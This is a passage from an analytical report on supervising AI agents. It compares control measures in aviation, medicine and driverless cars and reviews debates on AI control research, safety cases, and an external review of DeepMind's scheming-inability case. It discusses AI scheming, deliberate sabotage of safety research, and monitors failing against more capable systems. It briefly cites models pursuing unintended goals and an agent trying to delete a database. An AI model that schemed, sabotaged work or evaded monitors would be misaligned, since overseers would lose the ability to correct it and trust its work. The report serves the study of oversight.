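Even a well-enforced cap limits harm only through the route it covers. A spending limit would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from promising a discount, because the promise required no immediate payment. An agent with no budget can still give bad advice, and an agent with read-only access to files can still reveal their contents. To set caps, a company therefore needs a list of the routes by which harm can leave the system. This list is usually much shorter than a list of everything that might go wrong inside the system, which is why caps help so much.

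Engineers may be able to list nearly every risk from a robot in a cage, because its arm can reach only so far and they can calculate how far it might throw whatever it is holding. The list is much longer for an agent that writes to people, because readers may act on what it tells them in ways that the company neither controls nor sees.

Some harms also do not grow in proportion to what the company has capped. Halving an agent's budget roughly halves what it can waste, but limiting the number of emails it can send does not reduce the damage from a leak proportionally, because one email with the wrong attachment can expose the whole customer database.

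## Where control and oversight reduce risk

Safeguards with known gaps can still prevent a great deal of harm. Airlines, hospitals and factories have relied on them for decades, and researchers have more recently measured the results of two AI systems that work within set limits.

### Aircraft, pumps and robots

A pilot who raises an aircraft's nose too far can cause a stall, in which the wings lose their lift. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, flight computers block commands that would exceed limits on angle, bank and speed. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits this "flight envelope protection" with helping to cut the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight by 91% compared with the previous generation of airliners. The newer generation had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, and had gone ten years without a fatal accident of this kind. These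 are the manufacturer's own figures, and newer aircraft are better in other ways too, so the protection probably does not account for the whole reduction. The figures are still useful evidence because they cover so many flights and fatal crashes are hard to overlook.

An aircraft's stall protection depends on working sensors. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection turned off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

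The computers can also cause a failure themselves. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down while its autopilot was on. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) cites 15 reported injuries. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, traced the weakness to a software update. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports that EASA ordered airlines to fit a computer without this weakness before each affected aircraft's first flight on 30 November. The fix covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family fleet.

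This was close to an ideal response to a risk that had escaped earlier checks. One aircraft failed, investigators worked out why, and a regulator had the power to ground every aircraft with the same fault. But the others kept flying for 29 days before the regulator grounded them, and a second failure in that time might have been worse than the first.

AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that the airline accident rate fell to 1.32 per million flights that year, but deaths rose to 394, mainly because of two crashes. IATA, the airlines' trade association, also warned that delays in accident investigations were holding back further improvements.

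The dose limits on infusion pumps address a known hazard. Medication errors fell after their adoption in the Australian study described earlier, although staff can still bypass the limits. The pumps also log each alarm and override, so a pharmacist can see which limits nurses override most often and check whether those limits are wrong. National reporting is less informative. The 56,000 adverse events mentioned earlier led the US Food and Drug Administration to demand better evidence from manufacturers, but nobody can calculate the risk of a single infusion from them because the total number of infusions is unknown.

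The main known hazard of an industrial robot is that its arm will strike or crush someone. Factories put a fence around the robot, with a switch that stops the arm when someone opens the gate. American employers must report any death at work to the government. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne counted 41 deaths in 26 years. In 78% of them, the robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. Fences work by keeping people away from the robot, so they give the least protection to people who have to repair it. The low total is encouraging, but we can't tell how much fences contributed to it without knowing how many hours people spent near robots.

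### A trial of AI in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every examination. In AI-supported screening, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist read every examination, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10.

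Screening with AI found 338 of the 420 cancers in its group (80.5%), while standard screening found 262 of 355 (73.8%). Both gave a correct all-clear to 98.5% of women without cancer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that in an earlier analysis of the trial, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers that appear after a clear result and before the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 after adjusting for group size (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because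 the result is also compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within the next two years. Some may be cancers caught unusually early, which is the purpose of screening, while others might never have harmed anyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from the women's later screenings should help settle this.

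The trial showed that a supervised AI can do at least as well as two specialists, with much less work. It tested AI and radiologists together and had no group with AI alone, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the radiologists corrected.

The design also protected the women in the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a safety check on the first 80,033 participants, which found that 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women were detected with AI and 5.1 without. The difference could have been due to chance, but it was good evidence that detection had not fallen. If detection had fallen, the researchers could have stopped the trial before enrolling everyone.

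The results may not carry over to other hospitals or even to the next version of the software. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The radiologists' skills might also change after years of working with AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. That update was an improvement because more of these cancers would get a second reader, but a later update might not be. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, therefore wants hospitals that adopt AI to keep monitoring its effects.

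### Waymo's crash record

A driverless taxi has much more freedom than the screening software, because nobody approves each turn. Waymo limits the areas where its taxis drive and has added cities gradually, from Phoenix in 2020 to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Federal rules require the company to report crashes.

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers, announced in September (Waymo, 2026), covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas, up to the end of June. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports a reduction of 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

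The result depends on how Waymo estimated the crash rate for human drivers. It started from police crash records for passenger cars in the same cities, left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It then raised the injury crash rate because, by a national estimate, people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo acknowledges that this estimate may not suit every city. But the correction makes little difference, because without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

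The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides independent support for the general result. The institute, a research body that insurers fund, removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though on few miles. The study still relies on Waymo for its mileage figures.

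David Harkey, the institute's president, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But he warned that the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Driverless-car companies have to report their crashes but not how many miles their cars drive, and only Waymo publishes its miles. So outsiders can't calculate how often the other companies' cars crash.

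Even Waymo's mileage is too small to reliably compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Roughly one person dies in a crash for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so only three or four deaths would be expected if humans had driven the same distance, and a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars could pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the federal regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin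 recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, while Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. The fault came to light because schools also recorded violations. Crash figures would not have revealed it until a child was hurt, because a car that passes a school bus usually hits nobody.

Waymo's low crash rate is mostly evidence that its cars drive well, and only indirectly evidence that supervision reduces risk. But limited service areas, gradual expansion and reporting let the company and its regulators find out how well the cars drove before millions of people depended on them.

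### What makes failures countable

In these cases, outsiders can recognise a failure. A crash leaves damaged cars, and a missed cancer usually appears later in a patient's medical record. Airlines, the Swedish researchers and Waymo count how often people use the system, so anyone can work out a failure rate and compare it with the rate for older aircraft, women screened without AI or human drivers. After a failure, a regulator, a hospital or the company can change the system or stop using it, and enough people and organisations survive to learn from what happened.

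A company could partly replicate this for a coding agent by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents and human programmers, then tracing every outage and data leak over the next six months to the change that caused it. The comparison would be rougher than the Swedish trial because one change may cause trouble only in combination with another. It would also miss harm to other companies unless they reported it. But it would be much more informative than a count of the actions a supervisor approved, and it requires no understanding of how the agent works inside.

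### The value of an incomplete safeguard

Suppose a company's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a £10 million loss, and a set of safeguards halves that chance. The safeguards save the company an average of £100,000 a year, so they are worth buying if they cost less than that, even though the loss could still happen.

The same reasoning applies to a disaster that could happen only once. If the chance is 1% a year, people have a 49% chance of getting through 70 years without it. Halving the yearly chance raises that to 70%. The remaining danger is far too high to accept for long, but the reduction gives people more time to find something better.

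That extra time helps only if someone uses it to make the agent safer. A company has reason to expect a safer agent later if its engineers learn how the agent fails while it is confined to a test system. Without that work, waiting gives the company no such reason, and its safeguards may get weaker if it keeps replacing the agent with a more capable one.

Supervision also gives people information they would not otherwise have. The JetBlue incident was a single failure, but it led to corrections on thousands of aircraft. If an AI company blocks an agent's attempt to delete a database, it keeps the database and learns that the agent makes such attempts. It can then look for the cause and warn other companies.

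Much of the harm from advanced AI is already familiar. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that people are using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, though data on how often remain limited. It distinguishes these documented harms from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe. Banks can check suspicious payments and companies can restore deleted files without knowing whether an AI could one day escape human control. The ability to reduce familiar harms in this way is a strong reason to supervise AI systems. These harms may not make up most of the total, however, since one sufficiently severe event could outweigh a very large number of frauds.

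### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case for supervision in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. New methods may arrive quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and people and institutions have to learn to use those products. They expect this process to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find and correct failures.

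Many forms of control lie between training a model so well that nobody needs to watch it and having a person approve everything it does. These include audits, monitoring, narrow permissions, and circuit breakers that stop a system when its behaviour leaves an expected range. Engineers have long used most of them on other technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that discussions of control tend to consider only the two extremes. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

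Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience over prediction. Experts disagree deeply about the future of AI, and a policy built on one forecast could do harm if that forecast is wrong. Resilience means preparing society to limit damage and recover whatever happens. For example, when someone asks an AI model to write a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email filter that blocks links to fraudulent websites protects people whether AI or a human wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also want better reporting of incidents and protection for whistle-blowers. They warn that restricting advanced AI to a few companies could make society more fragile, because many people would then depend on the same few systems.

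Breast screening fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in 2021 and published its full results in 2026, and its researchers still call for caution. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using the leading systems every week by early 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish trying a chatbot from relying on AI for decisions that matter, and most of those 700 million may be doing the former. Coding agents fit the account less well. They can change live systems, companies adopted them within a few years, and Anthropic has already made automated approval the default in Claude Code.

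People who expect AI systems far more capable than humans reject the comparison with electricity. Scott Alexander made their case with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). One concern is that AI could speed up AI research. A company could then develop a very capable system and use it internally, where slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not delay it. Controls that worked on weaker systems might fail against one that can find flaws its supervisors have missed. Resilience would not help if the first serious failure left nobody able to recover.

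Narayanan and Kapoor answer that intelligence does not automatically bring power. They argue that a system can do little harm if people don't give it the means, so people should focus on limiting what it can access. This is sound advice for a company with one agent and a good permission system. It is harder to follow when competitors gain an advantage by giving their agents more access. The oversight games described earlier also suggest that supervisors do worse as the system they supervise becomes more capable relative to them.

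Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with forecasters of rapid progress to set out what the two sides agree on. They agree that AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right aims, remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that transparency, audits and incident reports help. They also accept that an AI able to do essentially everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They therefore disagree much less about what supervision can do for present systems than about how long people will be able to supervise AI systems effectively.

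### Whether control research is the right priority

Even people who expect very capable AI disagree about how much effort to put into supervising it. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticises work on "AI control". The term here has a narrower meaning than in the report so far. It refers to preventing harm from an AI that may be deliberately working against its developers.

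A common plan in AI safety is to have early advanced AIs do much of the research needed to make later, far more capable ones safe. Control research addresses the danger that an early AI will deliberately sabotage this work. Wentworth thinks disaster is more likely to come from "slop", work that looks right but isn't. For example, an AI might, without intending sabotage, produce a flawed method for aligning a superintelligence, and human researchers who can't spot the flaw might accept the method and build the system. A monitor for sabotage would not catch this error. He also doesn't expect measures designed for early systems to keep working on a superintelligence.

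The fruit-fly analysis described earlier is a small example. The agent's figure looked right, and there was no sign of deceit. The biologists found the mistake only because they knew how the analysis should be done. For an unsolved problem, reviewers would have no agreed method to compare the agent's work with.

Defenders of control research can accept much of this. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit group, proposed using control to get safely through a period in which AIs are useful enough to do important work but developers cannot be sure of their motives. They did not expect control to work on later AIs vastly more capable than people. An AI could cause serious harm in the earlier period, and preventing that would leave more time for other research. Catching an AI in deliberate sabotage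 would also give developers and governments much stronger evidence of the danger than any argument could.

The choice of what to work on also depends on how much of each danger the work can remove, not only on which danger is larger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% through honest mistakes and 4% through sabotage, and a team could remove either a hundredth of the risk from mistakes or a tenth of the risk from sabotage. Working on mistakes would reduce the total risk by 0.2 percentage points, and working on sabotage would reduce it by 0.4, so the team should work on sabotage although it is the smaller danger. Different figures could reverse that answer, and nobody has good estimates of any of them. As more people work on one problem, the easiest gains run out, which is a reason for the field to divide its effort.

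Wentworth's criticism is strongest against a developer that treats protection from sabotage as a solution to the whole problem. It hardly applies to a hospital's dose limits or a company's backups, because the money for those would otherwise go to other ordinary expenses, not to research on superintelligence.

### False assurance

A safeguard can increase total harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a monitor halves the chance that any one task goes wrong, and the company is reassured enough to give its agents three times as many tasks. The expected number of failures rises by 50%. The extra work may justify the additional failures, but the company should not describe the change as a reduction in risk.

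Manheim and Homewood describe organisations that install controls without defining the risks or measuring whether the controls work. They regard this as "safety-washing" that may cause additional harm. They argue that without outside review or public documentation, customers cannot tell a useful safeguard from one that exists for show. False assurance may also lead governments to put off harder decisions about dangerous systems if companies can point to a supervisor and a monitor.

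It is better to state where the evidence for a safeguard stops, and to require new evidence before going beyond that point, than to remove a working safeguard and bring back the harm it prevents. For example, Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so its 82% reduction in injury crashes on city streets does not show how safe its cars are at freeway speeds.

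## Deciding whether supervision is enough

A company that relies on supervision should be able to say which harms that supervision prevents, and let someone else check. Manheim and Homewood put this burden on whoever develops or deploys the system, and they do not accept "a human is in the loop" as a sufficient answer. They propose a seven-entry form that the company completes for each safeguard.

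The table shows how a company might complete the form for two versions of the coding agent. It combines the main safeguards for each version. In one, the agent works on a test copy of the billing system and an engineer decides whether to release its changes. In the other, the agent changes live systems itself while a monitor watches and an engineer is on call. Italics mark what the company cannot fill in.

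| Entry | Test copy, human release | Free to change live systems |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Isolated copy with release by an engineer | Monitor with an engineer on call |
| Timing and type | Technical and human control before release | Oversight during operation, log review afterwards |
| Risks addressed | Deleted records, wrong charges and outages, as listed in the risk register | The same listed risks. *Effects on connected systems: no complete list* |
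| Human involvement | An engineer reads each change and its test results, then releases it to 1% of customers | An engineer responds to alarms but sees few changes before they take effect |
| Conditions for it to work | The copy has no route to live systems and behaves like them. The engineer has time to read | *Time to detect, understand and stop a harmful change: none for a deletion, unknown for many others* |
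| Ways it can fail | The copy differs from the live system, or the engineer approves without reading | Missed alarm, late response. *Failures that pass through other firms' systems: unknown* |
| Review plan | Planted errors every three months, and a new review for each new model or tool | The same dates. *Harm outside the company: no record to review* |

The last column has gaps because nobody has the facts needed to fill them. The conditions entry is the most serious gap, because an alarm comes too late to prevent a deletion. For a slower failure, such as the double charge described earlier, the company could give a real figure and test whether its staff can meet it.

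A complete form can still be wrong, because even with the test copy, the engineer may not foresee what a change will do elsewhere. The safeguard therefore also needs a release to 1% of customers and a quick way to restore the old code.

The company could fill some gaps by changing the second version. If the agent could only move files to a folder that empties after a month, staff would have a month to notice a wrong deletion. Each change like this gives the agent less freedom and brings it closer to the first version.

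### Five levels of maturity

Manheim and Homewood also describe five levels of practice, adapted from a model that Microsoft researchers published in 2023.

1. The team has not defined the risks, or uses safeguards without measuring them, and publishes nothing about how they work.
2. The team publishes its safeguards, but they miss key risks. It often claims wrongly that oversight deals with a risk, or that a risk is not yet serious enough to need action.
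3. The team correctly publishes which safeguards address which risks, but does not yet monitor all the important ones.
4. The team also analyses trade-offs and publishes its safeguards with the model, but covers only some stages of development or has no continuous monitoring and reviews fixed in advance.
5. The team has safeguards for all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems. It publishes them before even internal use, acknowledges unknown risks and prepares to adapt.

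A company that published the second column and left the gaps visible would be at about level 3. If it wrote "an engineer supervises all changes" instead of showing them, it would drop to level 2.

The levels describe how well a company manages supervision, and a high level does not mean little risk remains. A developer could follow every practice at level 5 and still have an agent too dangerous to release, while the maker of a text adventure game might do almost no harm at level 1.

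### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, not just a description of its safeguards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains several forms this argument can take. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause a given harm. A control argument is that the AI could cause the harm, but safeguards will prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that people can trust the AI not to cause the harm.

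The company would make a control argument about the agent on the test copy. It might claim that the agent will cause no more than £20,000 in losses a year, because the agent cannot reach live systems, the engineer rejects most harmful changes, and staff can reverse the rest before losses reach that amount.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in such an argument. Someone might object that the engineer releases 60 changes a day and cannot be reading them all. The company could answer with evidence, such as the share of planted errors that the engineer catches. It could also change the system, perhaps by allowing only five releases a day, or accept the doubt and estimate the harm that might result.

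Developers tend to overlook reasons their own arguments might fail, so Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to take part with the explicit job of finding flaws. But outsiders can raise only the doubts that occur to them. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety about rare, severe failures. They note that engineers developed safety cases for mature technical systems, and they leave open whether the method suits AI that changes quickly. A step in the argument that holds whatever causes a failure, such as one based on an enforced cap on total losses, is less exposed to unknown risks.

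### How confident the argument allows anyone to be

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in part of a safety case about AI use in cyberattacks. The conclusion of that part required all seven of its components to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they had to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If they had been 90% confident in each, they would have been only 48% confident in the conclusion.

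Multiplication assumes that the components are independent. The researchers also added up the doubts, which gives almost the same answer here, because seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. This sum is an upper limit on the total doubt even if the components are related. The researchers expected a complete safety case, with many more components, to be harder still.

Separate arguments for the same claim can help, but a shared mistake would remove much of the benefit, as it does with layered monitors.

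The estimates for individual components are uncertain. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, a structured way to collect expert estimates, with language models in place of the experts. This makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect, but it doesn't ensure that the estimates are accurate, and models that make the same mistakes may agree on a wrong one.

The risk estimate in a safety case is also different from reviewers' confidence in the argument behind it. Suppose the estimate is a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the chance could be one in ten. Their overall estimate is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, which is 50 times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so lowering the figure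 in the safety case would hardly reduce it.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

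Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and a level of stealth that only the most skilled people have. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these requirements.

The first step was to argue, by comparison with employees, that if people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis to support that premise and offered two counterexamples. One was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The other was Knight Capital's trading loss. In both cases, ordinary checks let through one harmful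 change to an important system, with no stealth involved.

CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight's loss of $460 million was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, whereas the safety case concerned deliberate harm, but a check that misses an accidental error may also miss the same change made on purpose.

The reviewers also objected that the safety case did not specify what human oversight would involve in practice. They considered an employee a poor analogy for AI, which works faster and on a larger scale, can produce more than people have time to review, and can fail in the same way across many copies at once. The people who oversee it may be tired, short of time or too ready to accept its output.

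They objected that the tests showed how the model behaved on particular tasks, while the claim in the safety case was about what it could do in use. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim but only weakly supported the broader one. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

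The reviewers argued that better product tests alone would not be enough. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, safety also depends on evidence about how an organisation works. For an AI company, this could include who may connect a model to a new system and what happens when an employee reports a problem. Such evidence matters because the product keeps changing. The safety case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of them, so the reviewers wanted the safety case to state what would make it invalid.

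The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument. They had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which the published argument did not meet. This does not establish how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

### What to do when the argument fails

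If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a developer can add safeguards and reassess the system, halt deployment, or recall the system if it is already in use. Ziosi and colleagues describe an order of preference from established safety engineering, in which developers first make the design itself safer, then add guards, and rely on instructions and warnings last.

The company could narrow the task by letting its agent edit only the files that control the billing page's appearance. The agent could still make the page unreadable, but it could not change what customers owe, so the safety case would need fewer steps.

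The company could also lower the agent's autonomy without replacing the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. It proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing an agent's behavior to others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that evaluators should measure how much an agent involves its user, because capability tests alone do not measure this. But more approval requests can exhaust the person answering them, so giving the agent a narrower task is often better.

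Delay makes sense if the company knows what evidence it is waiting for, such as the results of three months of releases on the test copy with planted errors. If it cannot name any evidence that would change its decision, it is choosing between using the agent as it is and not using it.

A company should set its rules for deciding whether supervision is enough before it sees the test results, when it has less reason to bend the rules. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers apply their published thresholds inconsistently. Some forbid the release of a model that crosses a threshold, while others only require stronger safeguards. Developers often leave no safety margin for errors in the tests.

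### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would rule out fully autonomous agents in advance. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. The examples here apply those levels to a complaint about a bill.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
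| Simple processor | Nothing that the program does next | The program displays the model's summary of the complaint |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The model sends the complaint to the billing or technical team |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what information | The model looks up the customer's last invoice |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | The model investigates and issues a refund with approved tools |
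| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model writes and runs a program to correct every similar invoice |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks grow with each level of autonomy because people give up more control. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code the agent can use and can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may create a security breach that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues compared benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and concluded that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

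In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Human control was useful here because those people had other evidence and enough time to check it. Someone who approves an agent's code often has neither the evidence nor the time.

How much the proposal would forbid depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. Under the table's definition, every agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous, including coding agents that many companies already use. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues limit the term to systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a test copy. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so it must be using a stricter definition than the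 table's. The narrower definition suits the argument better, since a well-built sandbox limits what code can do no matter who wrote it.

The evidence is a qualitative review that did not measure how fast the risks grow. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some benefits, such as help and efficiency, can also grow with autonomy. A company could therefore accept that more autonomy makes its agent riskier and still argue that, for a particular task, the benefits grow faster.

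### A narrower ban and six objections to it

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy by who sets the goal. It takes three levels of autonomy from a 1990 model. Systems at the first level achieve the objectives they are given, those at the second adapt to changes around them, and those at the third develop their own objectives. The paper opposes third-level systems that operate without responsible human oversight. A coding agent with free access to live systems would not normally reach the third level, because a manager sets its goal, so the paper's ban would not cover many dangerous agents.

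Their 12 arguments cover risks ranging from human extinction to bias, job losses and cyberattacks. They also cite a count of AI incidents in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 after February 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so the rise probably reflects wider use and more press attention as well as new dangers.

Adewumi and colleagues then answer six objections, two of which are about whether full autonomy is dangerous at all. Some philosophers hold that a truly autonomous agent must be ethical, because autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense means acting on universal moral principles. The researchers reply that people are autonomous and still start wars. Others hold that full autonomy is unattainable because an AI could never rationally change its final goal. The researchers reply that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence, and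 that tests have already found models pursuing goals other than those they were given.

Adewumi and colleagues answer three objections that autonomous AI could be made safe in other ways. The first is to build it to be friendly from the start, but they say developers already aim for this and their training methods have harmful side effects. The second is to rely on developers' safety procedures, which they say help but don't guarantee anything. The third is to have the AI adapt its behaviour to help people reach their goals, but they say a system able to change its goals might stop cooperating.

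The remaining objection is that people slow progress. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their autonomy. This is their least complete answer, because they do not weigh that loss against the illnesses or accidents that faster progress might prevent.

The proposed remedy, "responsible human oversight", also needs more detail. It leaves developers and others to decide what the term means for each use, so it is subject to all the problems that make human supervisors unreliable.

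### The costs of holding back

Deciding not to use a system also harms people, though they are harder to identify. A hospital in the Swedish breast-screening trial that had waited until no doubts remained would have gone without a method that found more cancers with less work. A company that keeps its coding agent off live systems may leave customers with a fault for an extra day.

Careful developers sometimes argue that if they hold back, less careful ones will take their place. Suppose a careful company's agent has a 1% chance a year of causing a serious failure at each customer, and a competitor's agent has a 3% chance. If the careful company withdraws, the expected number of failures falls only if fewer than a third of its customers switch to the competitor.

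This can be a good reason to stay in the market, but every developer, including a careless one, can say the same about its rivals. The argument also covers only customers' direct losses. The careful company may speed up a race to build more capable agents if it stays, and may make regulation more likely if it leaves. The argument is much weaker if the same rule binds all the competitors.

### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

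The usual way to weigh benefits against harms is to multiply each by its probability. Suppose an agent would earn a company £5 million a year for ten years, or £50 million in total. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, in which case it would earn nothing and cause a permanent loss of £100 million. The expected value of using it now is 0.9 × £50 million − 0.1 × £100 million, or £35 million, so by this method the company should go ahead.

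But if a year of testing would reveal the fault, the company could wait and then use the agent only if it had no fault. It would lose a year's earnings, and the expected value would be 0.9 × £45 million, or £40.5 million. Waiting is better, even though immediate use looked profitable. If testing could not reveal the fault, waiting would only cost money.

Waiting is better only because the harm would be irreversible. If the company could stop a faulty agent after losing £5 million, immediate use would be worth £44.5 million, and the company would do better to start now and learn from experience.

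The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for this second approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers, with resilience, which copes with them after they appear. Since nobody can predict most dangers, he thought societies should usually rely on trial and error and keep resources free to deal with whatever goes wrong. Trying to prevent every imagined harm uses up those resources and blocks innovations that would have made people safer. His argument is persuasive only for errors that people can notice, survive and correct.

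David Collingridge described a difficulty with learning by experience in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. A company can easily remove a coding agent in its first week. After five years, when the programmers who understood the billing system have left, the company may be unable to manage without the agent. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply later. For the company, this could mean keeping some programmers in practice and making sure it can replace the agent.

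In the example, waiting is better whenever the chance of a fault is above about 5%. If the company knows only that the chance is between 1% and 30%, it can't decide from this calculation alone. Someone who favours precaution would then reject the agent unless the company could survive the worst outcome. If applied to every conceivable disaster, this rule would forbid almost everything, including waiting, which has its own dangers. The rule is most reasonable when somebody can describe a plausible route to permanent harm and little would be lost by waiting.

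### Who should have to prove what

In many industries, the maker of a dangerous product has to show that it is safe enough before selling it. The maker knows the product best, can pay for tests, and profits from the sale. These reasons also apply to AI developers. There is also a case for not letting developers decide for themselves what counts as safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, not the individual companies.

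A developer cannot prove that no unknown risks exist, so a rule that required this would amount to a ban. A rule can reasonably require the developer to show how much harm a surprise could do through each route out of the system, and how people would recover. The company with the test copy could probably show this. The form for the agent on live systems has gaps where this could not be shown.

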